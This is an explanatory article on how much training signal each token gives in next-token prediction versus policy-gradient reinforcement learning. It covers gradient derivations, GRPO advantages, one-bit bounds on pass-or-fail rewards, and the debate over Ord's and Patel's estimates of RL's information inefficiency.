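# Training signal per token in next-token prediction and policy-gradient reinforcement learning

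## How each method turns tokens into a weight update

Large language models learn from text in two main ways. In next-token prediction, developers feed a model existing text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most current models go through a long stretch of prediction on general text (pretraining), usually a shorter one on chosen example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then reinforcement learning.

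Developers measure both kinds of training in tokens. Suppose one run trains on a trillion tokens of text and another on a billion tokens that the model generated itself. The thousand-to-one ratio would show which run shaped the model more if each token changed the weights by the same amount in both runs. To check whether it does, one can trace how a single token changes the weights under each method.

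### Prediction: observed token minus predicted probabilities

At each position in a text, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v and p(v) for its probability,

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so whatever one token gains the others lose.

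Training then needs a measure of error. Next-token prediction uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where y is the token that came next in the text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.7 costs 0.36 (in natural logarithms); a token at 0.1 costs 2.3. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σᵤ exp(z(u))

and the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes, follows in two steps. The derivative of the first term with respect to z(v) is −1 if v is the observed token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(z(v)) divided by the sum, which is p(v) again. Training moves against the gradient, so each logit changes in proportion to

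1[v = y] − p(v)

where the bracket equals 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. In words: observed token minus predicted probabilities. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (2026) reaches the same expression by a longer route, through the derivative of each probability in turn. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes it down as the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which applies the identical loss to a different kind of text.

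Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the text continues with the third. The logit changes are (0 − 0.7, 0 − 0.2, 1 − 0.1), or (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). Adding these changes in full to the logits moves the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. The second token becomes slightly more probable even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell much further. If the first token had come next, the changes would have been (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), a smaller correction because the model had already given that token a probability of 0.7.

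Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, turns this error vector into a change of the weights. For each weight, it multiplies every entry of the vector by the weight's influence on the corresponding logit and sums the results. Reinforcement learning on language models uses the same procedure, so the two methods can mostly be compared at the logits. In next-token prediction, a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand error vectors, each with its own target. The model can compute them all in one pass because the preceding tokens at every position come from the text.

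### One observed token, not a full distribution

The error vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, but the text supplies only one token at each position, not a full target distribution. The other entries come from the model's own predictions. In the example above, the −0.7 and −0.2 would be the same whether the second token was a good continuation or gibberish.

The updates reflect the distribution of next tokens only when averaged over many observations. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but writers who reach this point in a text continue with them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Averaged over many such occurrences, each token's logit change is its true frequency minus its predicted probability, which gives (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). A single occurrence gives a much cruder estimate of these differences. Because long passages rarely recur word for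 word, a model has to average across contexts that are merely similar.

Another model can supply the whole distribution at once. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns, so a teacher with the right frequencies would give (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) at the first encounter. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. With only the teacher's written output, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the target becomes a single 1 on the token the teacher happened to produce, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

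In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) calculate exactly how much it helps to train on a teacher's full predicted distribution instead of observed labels in generalized linear models, a family of simple statistical models that includes logistic regression. They prove that both methods converge to the same solution, but training on the teacher's predictions gives estimates that vary less around it, because it removes from each gradient the variance that comes from the label being one random draw. This reduction is larger when the labels are less predictable. They then trained small GPT-2 language models on slices of web text sorted by entropy, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next token. Models trained to match a teacher's predictions reached a given loss in fewer steps on every slice, and the gain was largest on the text that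 was hardest to predict.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) found no such advantage when it compared training agents on tokens sampled from a teacher with matching the teacher's full distribution at the same positions. By its measure, students trained on sampled tokens recovered an average of 84.2% of the teacher's advantage and those trained on full distributions recovered 82.0%, which is no clear difference. Sampling also avoided the need to store the teacher's logits. This result is compatible with the earlier finding. If both methods reach the same result and full distributions only reach it sooner, finished models can easily score about the same. A full distribution is a cleaner signal than an observed token, but many observed tokens can substitute for it.

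### Policy gradient: the same vector with a multiplier

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs instead of copying existing text. It receives a prompt and samples an answer token by token from its own probabilities. Each complete output is called a rollout and receives a reward, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training aims to raise the average reward over the rollouts the model would produce.

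The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate the reward. A program that checks a sum has no slope with respect to the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard way round it. The average reward is a sum over all possible rollouts of the probability of each times its reward, and only the probability depends on the weights. The gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P. Substituting that turns the gradient of the sum back into an average over rollouts, which one can estimate by sampling some:

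gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log P(rollout)]

The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token contributes the reward times the gradient of log p(y), where y is now the token the model sampled. Because −log p(y) is the cross-entropy loss, a policy-gradient update is the same as a next-token prediction update on the model's own output, except that the reward multiplies each token's gradient.

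In practice the multiplier is seldom the raw reward. Algorithms subtract a baseline, some estimate of how well the model does on the prompt anyway, and the difference is the advantage, A. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the resulting change at the logits: up to the step size, each one moves by

A × (1[v = y] − p(v))

or advantage times (sampled token minus predicted probabilities).

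Where does A come from? One common answer is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then adopted for its reasoning models. The model writes a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) spells the formula out for rewards of 0 and 1, where it is easy to try. If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing on that round.

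In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, so one number could multiply the updates for about a thousand tokens, including both decisive tokens and filler. Lambert notes that this is generally true of methods without a critic. A critic is a second model that predicts the reward still to come, which lets the advantage vary from token to token.

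Suppose the model samples the first token from the same three-token vocabulary, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rollout does somewhat worse than its group, giving an advantage of −0.5. The logit changes are then −0.5 × (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1), or (−0.15, +0.10, +0.05).

| Method | Token in the update | Multiplier | Change in the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | third, observed in text | 1 | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) |
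| Policy gradient | third, sampled | +1 | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) |
| Policy gradient | first, sampled | +0.5 | (+0.15, −0.10, −0.05) |
| Policy gradient | first, sampled | −0.5 | (−0.15, +0.10, +0.05) |

The top two rows are identical. Next-token prediction and policy-gradient reinforcement learning produce the same update when the model samples the token that a training text would have supplied and the advantage is 1.

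The update in the bottom row has no counterpart in ordinary prediction. It lowers the probability of the first token without indicating which token should replace it. The other two logits rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities, so the second gains twice as much as the third because its token was already twice as probable. The update would be the same even if the third token were the right one.

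*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this pattern and tests how much it can improve a model. The paper differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm, so its formulas carry an extra factor of the sampled token's probability, but the split among the other tokens is the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, was trained using only its incorrect answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% for GRPO, which also rewards correct answers. The paper's explanation is that the model already gave decent probability to good alternatives, which became more likely as training made the bad ones less likely. If so, the method should help much less when a model's second choices are no better than its first.

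### Who chose the token, and what multiplies it

*DeepSeekMath* gathers the whole family into one formula: a training method takes the gradient of log p for each token, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages over some source of data. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 and the data are outputs that people selected. For GRPO the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage and the data are rollouts from the current model. (The complete GRPO objective also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from a reference model. Zhu and colleagues argue that neither changes the basic picture.)

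Both differences seem to matter in practice. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One sampled answers from the initial model, the other from the current model. They did about equally well early on, when the model had hardly changed, but sampling from the current model later did clearly better. GRPO did better still. The paper attributes this to GRPO's coefficient, which gives correct answers different weights and penalizes wrong ones. That comparison is less clean because the source of the reward also changed. GRPO used a trained reward model, while the other two methods used a rule that checked the answer.

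The two differences are also connected, because fresh samples from the model have a peculiar property that text lacks. Drop the multiplier and consider just the sampled token minus the predicted probabilities. The model samples the first token 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, so the average is

0.7 × (+0.3, −0.2, −0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) = (0, 0, 0)

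The average update is zero whatever the probabilities are, because token v is sampled with probability p(v) and the formula then subtracts p(v). The same cancellation happens at every position of a long rollout, regardless of the preceding tokens. If a model trained on its own unfiltered output, its first update would therefore be zero on average.

For text, the corresponding average was the true frequency minus the predicted frequency, which reaches zero only once the model predicts as well as it can. In this sense, each token of text provides its own correction and a generated token does not. Text comes from outside the model, so each token is evidence about what the model should predict, whereas a generated token only reflects what the model already predicts.

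The average policy-gradient update therefore comes entirely from the correlation between the reward and the sampled tokens. If tokens that raise the chance of success appear more often in high-reward rollouts, their contributions to the update no longer cancel, which leaves a net update toward them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) argues that without the reward, the generated text contains no useful signal for improving at the task, and that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. It adds that resampling helps because features correlated with reward accumulate over many rollouts while the rest average out.

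The zero average also explains why subtracting a baseline, the same number for every reward, does not change the average update. The subtracted term is that number times zero. A baseline can still greatly change the noise in any one batch, where the cancellation is only approximate. Lambert shows that the average update stays the same for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled token. GRPO's group average slightly violates this condition because it includes the rollout's own reward, but for a plain group mean this only shrinks the expected update a little.

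### When the answer is a single token

In one special case the two methods can be compared exactly. Let the whole task be to produce one token, with reward 1 for the right one and 0 for any other. Say the third token is right. With probability 0.9 the model samples something else, the reward is 0, and (without a baseline) nothing happens. With probability 0.1 it samples the third token and receives the update (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), the very one that prediction would have given. The average is

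0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) = (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09)

The 0.1 is the pass rate, the probability that a rollout on this prompt succeeds. So the expected policy gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this holds in general. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the pass rate p, while maximum likelihood follows the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from cross-entropy instead and writes it as a policy gradient whose reward is 1/p for the observed token.

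On average, the two methods update the weights in the same direction, but by different amounts. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the average reinforcement learning update is a thousandth the size of the update from training on the answer once. Next-token prediction makes its largest updates where the model finds the answer most surprising, but plain policy gradient makes its smallest average updates there because the model rarely samples the answer.

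GRPO reduces this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. For 0/1 rewards in a large group, that standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the factor changes from p to √(p/(1 − p)). At a pass rate of 0.1, the factor is 1/3, compared with 1/10 for plain policy gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead divides by the average reward, which in effect averages over only the successful rollouts. As the number of rollouts per prompt grows, its expected update approaches the full likelihood gradient. If every rollout for a prompt fails, none of these methods gets any signal from that prompt.

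Part of the identity also holds for longer answers. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the gradient for imitating a model's own successful rollouts is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. So with pass-or-fail rewards, one step of reinforcement learning amounts to one step of supervised fine-tuning on the successful rollouts, multiplied by the success rate. The equality holds at the weights that produced the rollouts. After a few steps on the same batch, the two updates differ unless the model generates new rollouts.

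In the one-token task, there is a single right answer, so a successful sample is the same as the observed token. This equivalence doesn't hold for proofs, because a correct proof can be written in many ways. The successful rollouts are proofs the model could already generate, with its own wording and detours. A human-written proof of the same theorem may contain steps to which the model assigns almost no probability, and next-token prediction would produce large updates toward those steps.

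In the one-token task, sampled tokens convert to observed tokens at a definite rate. At a pass rate of 0.1 and without a baseline, a billion sampled tokens move the current weights as far, on average, as a hundred million observed ones. Longer rollouts have no such rate, because two prompts can have the same pass rate while one takes a hundred tokens to answer and the other ten thousand. Each rollout for the second prompt uses a hundred times as many tokens but still receives only one score.

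## The case that reinforcement learning gets very little information per token

Because token counts are hard to compare between the two methods, one can count information instead. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events give more information. A token of text usually carries a few bits, while a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit on average, even for a rollout of ten thousand tokens. In the autumn of 2025, several writers concluded that reinforcement learning gives a model thousands or even millions of times less information per token than pretraining does.

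### Three versions of the argument

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines argue that supervised learning provides a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens in an episode (a rollout or training example). Policy gradient learns only through the advantage, which provides a roughly constant number of bits however long the episode is. They estimate that with episodes of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

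They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning seems to need so few trainable parameters. In one experiment they trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, that comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Even the smallest version had about 3 million of these, almost ten for every bit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, now gives this estimate as the reason to choose smaller LoRA sizes for reinforcement learning.

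*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much information frontier models get from each token in pretraining. Identifying one token out of 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most an untrained model could learn from it. Once a model has learned how common each token is, identifying the next one takes only about 11 more bits. A model that also makes good use of the preceding text can predict the next token fairly well, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain to be learned from it for most of pretraining.

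For reinforcement learning, Ord bases his estimate on the length of rollouts. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. One bit spread over more than 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agents that carry out long tasks on a computer get even less information per token. The evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, including both what it read and what it wrote. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would put the yield below one bit per million generated tokens. At 3 bits per token, text provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the AIME problems and about 3 million times as much as the agent tasks. Ord expects the gap to widen as companies train on longer tasks.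 He quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who said that a model trained on month-long projects would learn slowly if it received only one bit per month.

The third version comes from the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel, who splits the quantity in two:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring training compute. Schulman and Ord focus mostly on the first factor, the number of samples per FLOP. In pretraining every token is a sample, while in reinforcement learning a sample takes a whole rollout. Patel adds that the second factor, the information per sample, is also very low when the model rarely succeeds, because another failure is expected and so provides little information.

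Counting FLOPs may even make reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that generating a rollout token by token makes poor use of the hardware, which spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit

All three versions depend on the one-bit limit, which has a short proof. Let S be whatever training could reveal about the task, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Let τ be the rollout, r its reward (0 or 1) and g the resulting update to the weights. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits gained by learning X, and the mutual information I(X; S) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about S. Everything below takes the current weights as given, so it counts only what is new to the model.

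1. The training program computes g from τ and r. A calculation cannot add information about S that its inputs lacked, a fact known as the data processing inequality. So I(g; S) ≤ I(τ, r; S).
2. The information in the pair is the information in the rollout plus whatever the reward adds for someone who has already seen the rollout: I(τ, r; S) = I(τ; S) + I(r; S | τ).
3. The model sampled the rollout from its own probabilities, with no access to S beyond what its weights already contained. So I(τ; S) = 0.
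4. The reward cannot reveal more about S than there is to learn from the reward itself, so I(r; S | τ) ≤ H(r | τ). A quantity with only two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

Putting the four together gives I(g; S) ≤ 1.

Step 3 is the information-theoretic counterpart of the zero average in the previous section. Morris and colleagues put the limit on information from k rollouts on one prompt at k times the entropy of the reward, which is at most k bits when the reward is pass or fail.

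The proof is also easiest to break at this step. An agent's rollout may include search results, error messages or the output of a program, all of which come from outside the model. The rollout then depends on S, and the update can carry more than one bit about S. The extra information may help less than one would hope, because if the reward were the same for every rollout, the updates on the model's own tokens would still average to zero, whatever the search results contained.

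Although the update is a vector with billions of coordinates, the reward contributes at most one bit to it, because the reward only selects between two updates that one can write down in advance. In the simplest case, with a raw reward and no baseline, one can compute the gradient of the rollout's log-probability before the checking program runs. The reward then determines whether training applies that gradient or does nothing. With a fixed baseline, the reward selects between two multiples of the same gradient.

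Someone with the initial weights, the prompts, the training code and its random seeds would therefore need only the list of rewards to rebuild the final model, as long as the arithmetic comes out the same each time. For Thinking Machines' mathematics run, that list would fit in the 40 kilobytes. The bound does not limit how far the weights move, though, because one bit can select between two very different models.

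### Several rollouts on the same prompt

Thinking Machines counted 32 bits for 32 rollouts on the same problem, which is too high if the problem has a single right answer. Suppose a model attempts such a problem eight times and answers 12 in five rollouts, 15 in two and 9 in one. Either one of these answers is right and only the rollouts that gave it pass, or none is right and all eight fail. That leaves four possible patterns of rewards, so the eight rewards together carry at most 2 bits.

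In general, K rollouts with M different final answers allow M + 1 patterns of reward, and the information is at most log₂(M + 1). Since M cannot exceed K, the limit for a group is

log₂(K + 1) bits

For 8 rollouts this is 3.2 bits instead of 8, and for 32 rollouts it is 5.0 instead of 32. If every problem in Thinking Machines' run had a single right answer, the total would fall from 320,000 bits to about 50,000, which would strengthen their point about capacity.

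The bound assumes that exactly one final answer is correct, that the checking program looks only at the final answer and makes no mistakes, and that the rollouts come from the current weights without access to the correct answer. Tasks such as writing proofs or programs don't meet the first condition, so one rollout's reward doesn't necessarily determine another's, and only the looser limit of K bits applies.

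A group of rollouts often provides much less information than even the tighter limit allows. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, the model gives them equal probability, and eight rollouts each try a different one. The chance that all eight fail is 99.2%. On average, the eight rewards together carry about 0.09 bits, compared with the limit of 3.2.

GRPO can also lose information because it makes no update when a whole group passes or a whole group fails. If all eight rollouts in a group give the same answer, the checker may provide up to one bit, but GRPO doesn't use it to update the weights. Comparing a rollout with its group can't raise the bound, because the comparison uses only the same rewards.

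### How the pass rate changes the count

One bit per rollout is the best case. In a footnote, Ord notes that a pass-or-fail task reaches it only when the model succeeds half the time. Patel makes the dependence on the pass rate central, using a task whose answer is a single token. If the model gives the right token probability p, being shown that token is worth log₂(1/p) bits. The reward on one attempt is worth, on average, at most

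h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The first term is the information in a success times the chance of success, and the second is the same product for failure. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, as much as being shown the answer, because a success in this task reveals the answer. But 99% of attempts fail, and each failure carries about 0.015 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

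| Pass rate | Reward on one attempt (bits) | Being shown the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to an untrained model guessing one token out of 100,000. At that rate, it takes about 92,000 attempts to collect as many bits as the model would get from seeing the correct answer once. This calculation assumes rollouts one token long. With longer rollouts, Patel's first factor shrinks as well.

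The top row, however, is not a valid comparison. It suggests that at a pass rate of 90% a model learns more from having its guess marked than from seeing the answer. But anyone who knows the right answer can also mark the guess, so the answer must give at least as much information. Readers of Patel's essay pointed out this flaw in his plot. The two columns measure different things, since 0.15 is the surprise when the model's most likely token turns out to be right, while 0.47 is an average over both outcomes, including the rarer and more surprising one.

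To compare like with like, one has to average both. Take the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that these are also the true chances of each token being right. Being shown the answer is then worth

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.16 bits

For reinforcement learning, the model samples a token and learns only whether that token was right:

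0.7 × h(0.7) + 0.2 × h(0.2) + 0.1 × h(0.1) = 0.81 bits

So learning the correct token provides more information than learning whether a guess was right, as it should. With only two possible tokens, the two figures would be equal, because ruling out one token identifies the other. The correction removes the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning at high pass rates but barely changes the figures at the bottom of the table, which Patel's argument relies on.

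A second problem is estimating how much of training happens at low pass rates. Patel plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale because each tenfold improvement takes, he argues, about the same amount of computation. On that scale, the region where a reward carries much information is a thin slice at the right-hand end. But the scaling laws he relies on describe how the loss falls as computation grows, not how the pass rate rises. Near the top of the range, it may be more natural to plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale, where going from 90% to 99% takes up as much room as going from 0 to 90%. That plot would make reinforcement learning look much better. I doubt that either scale is right for the whole of training, and the argument doesn't need one that is.

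What survives is a simpler claim: on a hard task a weak model almost never succeeds, so pass-or-fail rewards teach it almost nothing.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* was written by a former supporter of Ord's wider argument who now disputes it, but it still holds that reinforcement learning suffers from a shortage of bits and cannot start without a reasonable pass rate. It uses these limits to explain the growing importance of mid-training, an extra stage of next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks to come. Mid-training raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins.

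A theoretical result points in the same direction. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. The number stays manageable for prompts where the base model's probability of giving a correct response is not too small. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it does not show that ordinary mathematics or coding tasks behave like this.

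### What a long demonstration is worth

The answers so far have been one token long, but Schulman's contrast relies on the assumption that the information in a demonstration grows in proportion to its length. The machine learning researcher Ahmad Beirami disputes this assumption. He agrees that a pass-or-fail reward reveals at most about one bit per rollout, but argues that a correct demonstration provides log₂(1/pass rate) bits about the task, a formula that does not include its length.

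Suppose a prompt has 1,024 possible responses, all equally likely under the model, and 128 of them are correct, so the pass rate is 1/8. Someone shows the model one correct response, picked uniformly at random from the 128. Identifying one response out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which is also the cross-entropy loss on that response. Of those 10 bits, 3 (log₂ 8) narrow the 1,024 responses to the 128 correct ones, and the other 7 only identify which correct response was picked.

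With N possible responses and a pass rate of α, the same subtraction gives

log₂(N) − log₂(αN) = log₂(1/α)

and N drops out. The derivation assumes that the model starts with no idea which responses are correct and that the demonstrator has no favourites among them. Real demonstrators do have favourites, but the separation between bits about the task and bits about the wording doesn't depend on that.

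By this measure, when a model already solves a prompt half the time, a ten-thousand-token demonstration and a single pass-or-fail reward each provide 1 bit of information about how to succeed. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the demonstration provides about 10 bits and the reward about 0.01. The demonstration's large advantage on hard problems therefore comes from their difficulty rather than its length.

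A demonstration's length can still affect how much information it provides, by lowering the pass rate. If the task is to reproduce a particular 1,000-digit number and the model can only guess, the pass rate is 10 to the power of −1,000 and the demonstration is worth 3,322 bits, or 3.3 per digit. Schulman's proportionality holds exactly in this case. Most tasks fall in between. A proof can be worded in many ways, but it may have several steps that every correct version must include, and each one lowers the pass rate of a model that hasn't learned it.

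A demonstration is worth more than a rollout only when someone else has already found it. If the trainer gets it by sampling from the model until an output passes, a pass rate of 1/8 means eight rollouts on average for 3 bits, or 0.375 bits per rollout. That is less than the 0.54 bits in each rollout's reward, because this procedure discards the failures.

Beirami's objection most weakens the figure of 1,000 for supervised fine-tuning, where the aim is to get better at a task and the exact wording of an example seldom matters. It weakens Ord's comparison less, because the aim of pretraining is to predict text in general, which includes learning facts, phrasing and style. But this means Ord's ratio compares bits about text with bits about success at a task.

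### Ceilings and what models actually learn

Ord himself stresses that these numbers are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it has learned. A limit of 3 bits for one method and 0.0001 bits for the other does not prove that the first teaches more, because a model might learn far less than the first limit allows.

For pretraining, part of the shortfall is unavoidable. Suppose a web page gives a stranger's phone number. The model's loss is about 3.3 bits on each digit, and although it can memorise the digits, no amount of training on such pages will make the next stranger's number easier to predict. Some of the 3 bits that Ord assigns to each token must be unpredictable in this way, and the share is probably large late in training, because the model has already learned much of what is predictable.

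Ord offers a rough check on his figure. He assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At 32 bits each, the parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. He is surprised by how closely this matches his figure and guesses that inefficiency in learning and inefficiency in storage happen to cancel. The check is weaker than it looks because it measures the weights' capacity rather than the information they hold, and at 16 bits per parameter the result would be 1.5 bits per token.

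His better argument relies on the firm upper bound on information per token in reinforcement learning, so it needs only a lower bound for pretraining. If pretraining had given GPT-4 less than one bit per million tokens, the model would have finished with less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters. A model that can discuss Ming dynasty politics, particle physics and Harry Potter surely holds more than that. Pretraining therefore very likely provides more information per token than reinforcement learning does on long agent tasks, though nobody knows how much more.

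Ord himself raises two other caveats. First, a trainer can give partial credit, so a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Second, some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters for anything. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) had already made the general point that bits in reinforcement learning are only a means to reward, so an agent has to weigh how useful each bit is against what it takes to acquire it. A communications engineer, by contrast, wants a channel to carry as many bits per second as possible.

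### Two predictions: narrower skills and slower scaling

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, its success with reasoning models needs explaining. Ord's best guess is that the shortage limits the range of skills a model learns, not how good it gets at each one. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which reinforcement learning took well past human level at Go and many Atari games. But training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and the superhuman Go player could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining was broader, because for every subject the developers had in mind, a model also trained on thousands they had not thought about. Users kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers did not know about. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Models would keep improving at the skills companies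 select, but that progress would be less informative about their other abilities.

High scores in mathematics and programming cannot show whether the skills learned through reinforcement learning are narrow, because companies train on those subjects directly. A test would have to use skills that nobody targeted. Even if the skills did turn out narrow, the shortage of bits would not be the only possible cause. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also describes models trained by reinforcement learning as uneven, but attributes this to a reward that covers only a small set of tasks. On that account, the remedy would be a wider range of tasks rather than more bits about the same ones.

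There are some data on the other prediction, which concerns how performance grows with computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord read the slopes off charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Increasing o1's inference computation 100-fold raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing its reinforcement learning computation 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation. Ord combined this with older estimates of how inference computation trades against pretraining, and concluded that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take roughly a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He called this "breathtakingly inefficient" and wrote that it fits the low information per FLOP.

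A reader pointed out that it does not fit as it stands. On charts like these the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation C:

score = a + b log₁₀(C)

Suppose reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation for the same information. Replacing C with C/10,000 gives

score = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀(C)

The line is lower, but its slope b has not changed. Returns diminish faster only if the information per FLOP keeps falling during training, so a constant disadvantage, however large, is not enough.

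Ord agreed that the theory did not have quite the right form to explain the data, and replied that he had meant to draw a loose connection between two large effects. He then suggested how part of it might still hold. While DeepSeek-R1 was learning to reason, its rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope halves. His own estimate requires a slope one third as steep as that of pretraining, so longer rollouts could explain a good part of the difference but not all of it.

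The critic expected the gap to be smaller than Ord estimated, with reinforcement learning needing 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, rather than 3 times as many. The critic also thought that holding rollout length fixed might narrow the gap further. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which estimate is right. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, describes the data on reinforcement learning scaling as thin. The training curves that Ord used come from one company and one mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the absolute amounts of computation from the original o1 chart.

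## The case that a few bits about success are worth more than many about text

In a July 2026 essay, the former supporter of Ord's argument explains why he now disputes it. He argues that if bits per token decided how much a model learns, reinforcement learning should barely work. Yet it often takes a model from hardly managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Sometimes ten updates bring a clear gain, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

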